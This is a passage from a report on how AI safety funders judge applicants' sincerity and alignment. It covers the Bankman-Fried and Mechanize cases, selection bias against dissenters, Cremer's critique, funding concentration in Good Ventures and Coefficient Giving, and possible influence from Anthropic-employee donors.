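Vague complaints are also hard to answer. Bankman-Fried wrote in the May 2022 discussion of *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that he was confused about where the concern over "specific, unspecified grants" was coming from. He had an interest in defending the fund, but he was right that nobody can investigate a grant without knowing which one it is. The fund published a list of its grants in early July.

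### Bankman-Fried's signs of commitment

The most expensive misjudgement of the period concerned the donor, Bankman-Fried. He had been involved in effective altruism since 2014, before there was much money in it. He was vegan, drove a Toyota Corolla, dressed shabbily and rarely took a full weekend off. He said he chose a lucrative career to give the money away, and that he planned to donate about 99 per cent of his wealth. MacAskill publicly praised the Corolla and the diet while discussing why honest signals matter. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

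Most of these signs required little sacrifice from Bankman-Fried. By driving a cheap car, he gave up some comfort but kept his $20 billion fortune. He shared a $30 million penthouse with nine other people. A tenth of its price was about 0.015 per cent of his fortune, equivalent to $15 for someone with $100,000. A colleague told MacAskill that the company had few other places to house staff in the Bahamas, which MacAskill found credible at the time. In return for these small sacrifices, Bankman-Fried gained the trust of a movement whose members worked for him and praised him in public.

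His early start is more troubling for funders, because it is the one sign on this list that nobody can acquire after the money arrives. He may have been sincere in 2014 and changed once he was rich. He may have been sincere all along and believed that his cause justified the fraud. Or he may have enjoyed the movement's company and approval without caring much about its aims.

Sam Bankman-Fried's own explanation doesn't settle whether he was sincere. After FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. According to Futurism, he said yes, then added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a forum post published soon afterwards, pointed out that he had apparently lied in many earlier interviews to improve his image, and that much of this one looked similar. He had just lost his customers'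 savings, and he might have preferred to seem cynical rather than foolish.

Another forum post, *SBF interview with Tiffany Fong*, said Bankman-Fried had probably acted as a naive consequentialist, someone who breaks ordinary moral rules whenever he thinks the results will be better and overlooks what can go wrong. The post added that this was compatible with a manipulative personality. If he was a naive consequentialist, he would have passed even a perfect test of shared aims. Independent audits and a proper board would have had a better chance of stopping him, whatever his motives. Grantees rarely have the leverage to demand these of a donor, but a funder can demand them of an organisation before giving it several million dollars.

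### Mechanize and the dispute over corruption

The founders of Mechanize are a harder case because nobody has shown that they lied. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, in 2022. In April 2025 he and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize to produce the simulated workplaces and training data that AI systems would need to do every job in the economy. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that the company called its potential market "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

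People disagreed about whether Epoch had ever made a commitment to AI safety that could be betrayed. *You Better Mechanize* describes Epoch as an AI safety organisation, but participants in a forum discussion doubted that it had ever been one. They noted that Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on the forum, so donors could easily have assumed that it shared their worries. They also noted that Barnett had been open about his unusual views. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had started the organisation to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned. He stayed at Epoch and said that its staff held a range of opinions.

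One participant gave three possible explanations for the founders' decision to start the company. They might have thought it would harm the world and started it for personal gain. They might have persuaded themselves that it was harmless because they wanted to start it. Or they might have formed their beliefs honestly. The participant thought the third most likely, because all three founders seemed to have doubted the standard arguments about AI risk for some time.

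Ben West defended a similar view in the discussion of Rowe's essay. He knew of few convincing cases in which AI money had corrupted someone who cared about safety. Mechanize's founders seemed to him to have unusual moral and factual beliefs that led them to the opposite conclusion from most effective altruists. He had also talked to someone who mainly learned from a safety fellowship that they didn't worry about extinction the way the other participants did.

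Caleb Parikh, who has worked as a grantmaker, replied that clever people who were corrupt would also seem thoughtful and have reasons that others found hard to dismiss. He said West was asking for more evidence than anyone was likely to get even if corruption were widespread, though he did not claim that the founders were corrupt. West answered that a lack of evidence was no reason to single out corruption as the explanation. Most of the people he knew who regretted having worked on AI capabilities said they had known they disagreed with their leaders but thought leaving would be worse.

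Both can be right. If corrupt and honest people would defend a decision with equally good arguments, an observer can't use the arguments to tell them apart and has to rely on his view of how common corruption is. Statements with a known date are more useful. Suppose 20 per cent of people who make such a move have been corrupted by money, and that 60 per cent of the honest ones had published the same views before they had anything to gain, compared with 15 per cent of the corrupted ones. An observer who finds such a record should lower his estimate of the chance of corruption from 20 to about 6 per cent, and one who finds none should raise it to about 35 per cent.

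Barnett's openness about his views therefore counts in his favour, and a funder could have learned from it before paying that he did not share the usual worries about AI. An applicant who says so is not an opportunist, even if his later work horrifies the funder. She may still want to fund him, since people on several sides of the debate have used Epoch's research.

Funders face a separate problem when an organisation's views change after it has received a grant. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds to cover its work until September 2025, long enough for its staff to change their minds about AI. One forum participant asked whether an organisation that changes its views should return unspent money if its donors would no longer have given it. Another wondered whether the same rule would apply to 80,000 Hours, which had recently narrowed its focus to AI. Funders could avoid such disputes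 by stating in the grant agreement which changes of purpose would require the grantee to consult them or return unspent money.

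## Who is left out when funders select for apparent agreement

A funder who has read about Mechanize may decide to ask applicants more carefully what they believe about AI, which would have been useful in Barnett's case. But many people who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree with their funders about how likely a catastrophe is, which research could prevent one, or whether AI companies can be trusted. A funder who treats such disagreement as a sign of insincerity will turn away people she should fund.

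Suppose 100 people apply, and the funder supports those who sound as if they think the way she does. Some of the applicants are opportunists who have studied her website to learn how to sound that way.

| Applicants | Apply | Share who sound right to her | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, share her opinions | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Sincere, think her strategy is wrong | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Opportunists | 20 | 70% | 14 |

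Opportunists make up 20 per cent of the applicants and 19 per cent of the grantees, so her test barely reduces their share. But dissenters make up a quarter of the sincere applicants and only a tenth of the sincere grantees.

Spence's theory explains why the test works so badly. Expressing agreement is harder for a dissenter than for an opportunist, because she has to misrepresent her views on a subject she cares about and he only has to read the literature.

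### Hiding disagreement

Dissenters can also learn to keep quiet. If a grant is worth $60,000 to an applicant and voicing her objections would cut her chance of winning it from 50 to 35 per cent, speaking up costs her $9,000 on average. If all 20 dissenters in the example hid their views and did as well as the applicants who agree, the funder would support 18 of them. A quarter of the funder's sincere grantees would then think her strategy was wrong, but none of them would tell her, and she might take their silence as evidence that she was right.

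Other people declare their loyalty before they disagree. A doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford told readers that most of the student's recent friends were effective altruists before criticising some of the movement's widely accepted ideas. The student also reported having read and mostly liked one of the community's best-known series of essays, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, and claimed to be "value-aligned", while objecting to the term. These assurances didn't affect whether the criticism was correct, but the student evidently expected some readers to dismiss it without them.

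In a small field, someone with an unpopular opinion can lose more than one grant. An essayist featured in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* worries that short timelines (the belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon) and increased funding lead to elitism. The essayist writes that AI safety circles can start to feel like "a cutthroat tournament" for grants, jobs, fellowships and rooms in shared houses. Someone who depends on the same people for work and housing has more reason to avoid annoying them.

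Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many AI safety applicants hide their opinions from funders. An ordinary survey might fail, since people who are afraid of funders may also distrust a questionnaire. Researchers in other fields address this by having each person toss a coin in private. People who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and the rest answer honestly, so no single "yes" is incriminating. If 400 grantees were asked this way whether they hide disagreement from funders and 62 per cent answered "yes", about 24 per cent would be hiding it, give or take 10 percentage points.

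### Cremer's objections

Researcher Carla Zoe Cremer drew on her experience of effective altruism from 2015 to 2020 to argue that the movement was harming itself by selecting for value alignment. She found no concise definition of value alignment in the public writing of the movement's main organisations. The term could mean supporting the movement, sharing its worldview or working on the most important problems.

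Her impression was that people counted as aligned once they had adopted enough of the movement's norms, which ranged from moral philosophy to diet and donations. Small disagreements were welcome, partly because critical thinking was one of the norms, but someone who questioned a central belief could seem like an outsider. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* makes a similar complaint, that effective altruists usually use the term to mean holding a package of orthodox philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely to mean simple dedication to doing good.

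Cremer described how this could get worse without anyone intending it. Leaders fund and hire people who think like them, and some of those people later choose grantees themselves. Because the movement prizes intelligence, anyone who questions a leader's decision risks seeming not to understand it. People who feel out of place leave or never join, which makes the next group of leaders more alike. Eventually nobody with influence disagrees strongly enough to demand that the movement re-examine its assumptions, and its mistakes go uncorrected.

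Cremer's strongest evidence was a comparison of two surveys. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2019, 81 per cent favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23 per cent of professional philosophers in the other survey. Cremer acknowledged that the effective altruists might simply be right. A movement devoted to doing the most good will also attract consequentialists, and the 81 per cent figure is for effective altruists in general rather than those who work on AI safety.

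The rest of her evidence was her own observation, and she said she didn't know how widespread the problem was. She also reported that other members shared her worries but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. That is direct testimony of self-censorship, but she gave no numbers, and people with such fears were probably more likely to confide in a known critic.

### The case for shared aims

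Cremer accepted that people who agree work together with less friction. A better argument for selecting for agreement is that funders cannot supervise much of the work they pay for. For example, the head of a group that tests AI models might find that a new model behaves worse than its developer claims. If the group publishes this, it could lose access to the next model. The grant agreement doesn't cover the situation, and the funder may never find out if she softens the report, so it has to rely on her wanting the public to know.

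That argument justifies choosing someone who cares about the result, but not preferring someone who shares the funder's diet or estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive. Cremer mostly objects to selecting for opinions and customs, so a funder could accept those objections and still select for shared aims.

Sincerity and agreement can't be separated completely, because a person who is convinced that AI poses no serious danger cannot be trying to reduce it. But a funder could limit its questions to the beliefs that a job depends on. The head of a testing group, for example, has to think that models might be dangerous and that outsiders should know when they are, but she doesn't need to believe that AI will probably cause human extinction. In a forum discussion about whom to trust with power, one participant suggested that character may matter more than philosophy, since people who are strongly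 attracted to money or don't understand their own motives are more likely to betray a cause. A funder would find those traits much harder to assess than opinions, which may be why opinions get so much attention.

Funders could also make disagreement less risky by asking every applicant for the best objection to the funder's strategy and giving credit for a good one. Opportunists would soon memorise some fashionable objections, but sincere dissenters could be honest without giving up the grant, and the funder would learn what they think.

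Some programmes, such as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research, already require little agreement. Pressure to conform is probably stronger for people who want to found organisations or become grantmakers, because those roles carry more discretion.

### What sociologists have found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions to study how people in the field form and spread ideas. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read the forums it recommends, choose a career on that basis and then follow the safety research posted on the same forums.

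A grantmaker may get less independent evidence than he thinks, because the applicant, her referees and the expert he consults may all have learned what good work looks like from the same forums. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that her project is good, and an outsider with a better idea might seem confused to all of them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

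In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed was especially interested in outsiders who approached the community for funding. She said some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and thought of the money as just another grant. This suggests that the fund also supported people who were not believers. Ahmed and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. So people may hide their membership from outsiders as well as their doubts from funders.

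The paper has limits as evidence about grants. Its aim was to describe how the community sustains itself, not to count the sincere people the community turns away. Its discussion of other research communities is deliberately brief, so it can't show that AI safety is more insular than, say, climate science. It also appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, which the editors saw as pressure not to criticise the computing community. The editors may have been right, but reviewers who share a paper's outlook are also less likely to notice its mistakes. Cremer made much the same complaint about effective altruism.

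Other research finds more disagreement inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with people working on AI safety, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to give their own views instead of deferring to others, and they disagreed more than an outsider might expect. But they were not a random sample, and people with secure positions can be franker than a nervous first-time applicant might be. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and likewise describe the group's ambitions to direct research as varied and contested.

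Researchers can disagree with their colleagues and still be cut off from other fields. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile links between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as discrimination. A grantmaker who asks his usual contacts about an applicant from AI ethics may therefore find that none of them know her.

### When most of the money has one source

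A rejected dissenter can try another funder if there is one that is large enough and thinks differently. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that over half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, and many organisations got about 80 per cent of their budgets from it. He called this "an extreme degree of centralisation".

The share has not clearly fallen since. In the table of funders near the start of this report, Coefficient Giving accounts for 74 per cent of the money given in 2025 and 56 per cent of that expected in 2026. The 2026 figure depends heavily on a guess that Longview's giving will grow almost sixfold. If Longview gave no more than in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67 per cent. Good Ventures' share is lower than any of these because Coefficient Giving now has other donors, but the same staff advise all the donors.

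Todd noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on whether digital minds could be sentient
- organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI
- many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of appearing to be under an American funder's influence

Each decision may have been reasonable, but a sincere and able applicant in one of these categories loses her best chance of funding before anyone reads her proposal. Coefficient Giving has called for more independent funders. It estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The estimate helps it attract donors, so it may be too high. Even so, Coefficient Giving is in effect admitting that the largest donor's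 restrictions exclude some excellent projects.

Having several judges doesn't always protect unusual projects either. The Long-Term Future Fund chose managers with different principles, then averaged their scores on a scale from −5 to +5. At one point a project needed an average above 2.9. Four managers who each gave a project 3 would fund it. If one manager gave it 5 and the other three gave it 2, the average would be 2.75 and the fund would reject it, even if the manager who gave it 5 was the only one who understood it.

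### Researchers who judge campaigners

Grantmakers may also prefer work that resembles their own. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied for AI regulation, argued this after several large funders turned the group down. He used LinkedIn and official biographies to classify grant staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund by their expertise. He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 per cent of one, which gave him the equivalent of five advocacy experts and 19 researchers.

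That is a ratio of almost four to one. It drops to about two to one if all five borderline cases are advocates, and rises to almost nine to one if all five are researchers. He also estimated that the field has three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and blamed the imbalance on the funders' backgrounds. But funders who had good reasons to prefer research would also hire researchers to judge it, so the numbers alone don't show bias.

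Open Philanthropy gave him other reasons for its rejection. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. It also said it had an especially high bar for groups of this legal type, which can lobby freely but whose donors get less favourable tax treatment. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the foundation has supported other advocacy through large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including its lobbying arm.

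The former director's complaint about procedure is more convincing. The email contained no scores and did not explain how the foundation had judged political skill. He had helped run competitions for homelessness grants, in which independent judges scored each application against published criteria. He suggested that AI safety funders do the same, while letting grantmakers overrule a score if they explain why. A grantmaker who has to award points for specific achievements would find it harder to reject someone merely for seeming wrong for the field.

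One grantmaker objected that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Published criteria do help imitators, as the theory of mimicry predicts, but mainly when the criteria are easy to fake. Points for "alignment with our mission" would reward anyone who had learned to sound committed. Persuading a senator to introduce a bill is harder to fake, and an applicant who has done it deserves the points whatever her motives.

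Private donors may repeat a large funder's mistake. When the group appealed for help, one forum user hesitated because every major funder had passed on it, and he thought they probably knew something he didn't. His reasoning is sensible only if the funders judged independently, but they may all have lacked people who understood lobbying.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

New donors could make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, and Anthropic's employees may soon be among the largest. Critics expect these employees to favour technical research over campaigns to halt AI development. A successful campaign would reduce the value of the shares that fund their donations. Many of them also work with people who believe a careful company should build advanced AI, and they may seek advice from others who agree. PauseAI, MIRI and a group called Evitable are unlikely to receive much of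 the money, according to Transformer.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. He has also acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But a reviewer that owns no shares may hesitate to publish something that would upset its donors.

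Some people think the distortion has already begun. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the refusal serves Anthropic's interests. There are other possible explanations. Coefficient Giving has said that it is badly placed to fund politically charged advocacy, and its staff may think that a campaign for a pause would fail. The field's preference for technical work also predates Anthropic's fortune. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes this kind of philanthropy as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues.

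The main reply to the critics is that Anthropic has thousands of employees with varied opinions, including some who criticise its safety policy. Staff at drug companies sometimes donate to groups that criticise the industry, and some Anthropic employees may do the same. One critic answered that if most of the donors lean the same way, even without being unanimous, groups that want to restrict AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.

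A commenter added that the selection starts at hiring. People who think it is wrong to build advanced AI rarely join Anthropic, so they are scarce among donors from the company whether or not owning shares affects anyone's judgement. Gifts that favour technical research could therefore reflect financial interest or honest opinion, which makes the critics' theory hard to test. Researchers could learn more by comparing employees who held similar views when they joined but now own very different amounts of stock.

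There appears to be no public data from 2026 on how Anthropic employees divide their donations between technical research and campaigns. Later records may be incomplete. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that some political groups concerned with AI safety hide some of their donors. If Anthropic employees funded campaigns against their employer's interests, those gifts might be among the hardest to find.

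Unlike opportunism, this distortion can occur when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose 50 people propose technical research and 50 propose campaigns for a pause, and all want to prevent a catastrophe. Donors who fund 80 per cent of the research and 10 per cent of the campaigns will give 89 per cent of their grants to research. No applicant has lied, so funders would find nothing wrong by interviewing applicants or checking references. Opportunists might notice where the money goes and propose technical work too, but the imbalance would exist without them.

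Paying grants in yearly instalments to guard against opportunists can make this problem worse, because a group that tests AI models then has to please its donors every year. If those donors own shares in the company whose models it tests, a group that already has four years of funding is better able to publish a damaging result than one that must seek renewal each year.
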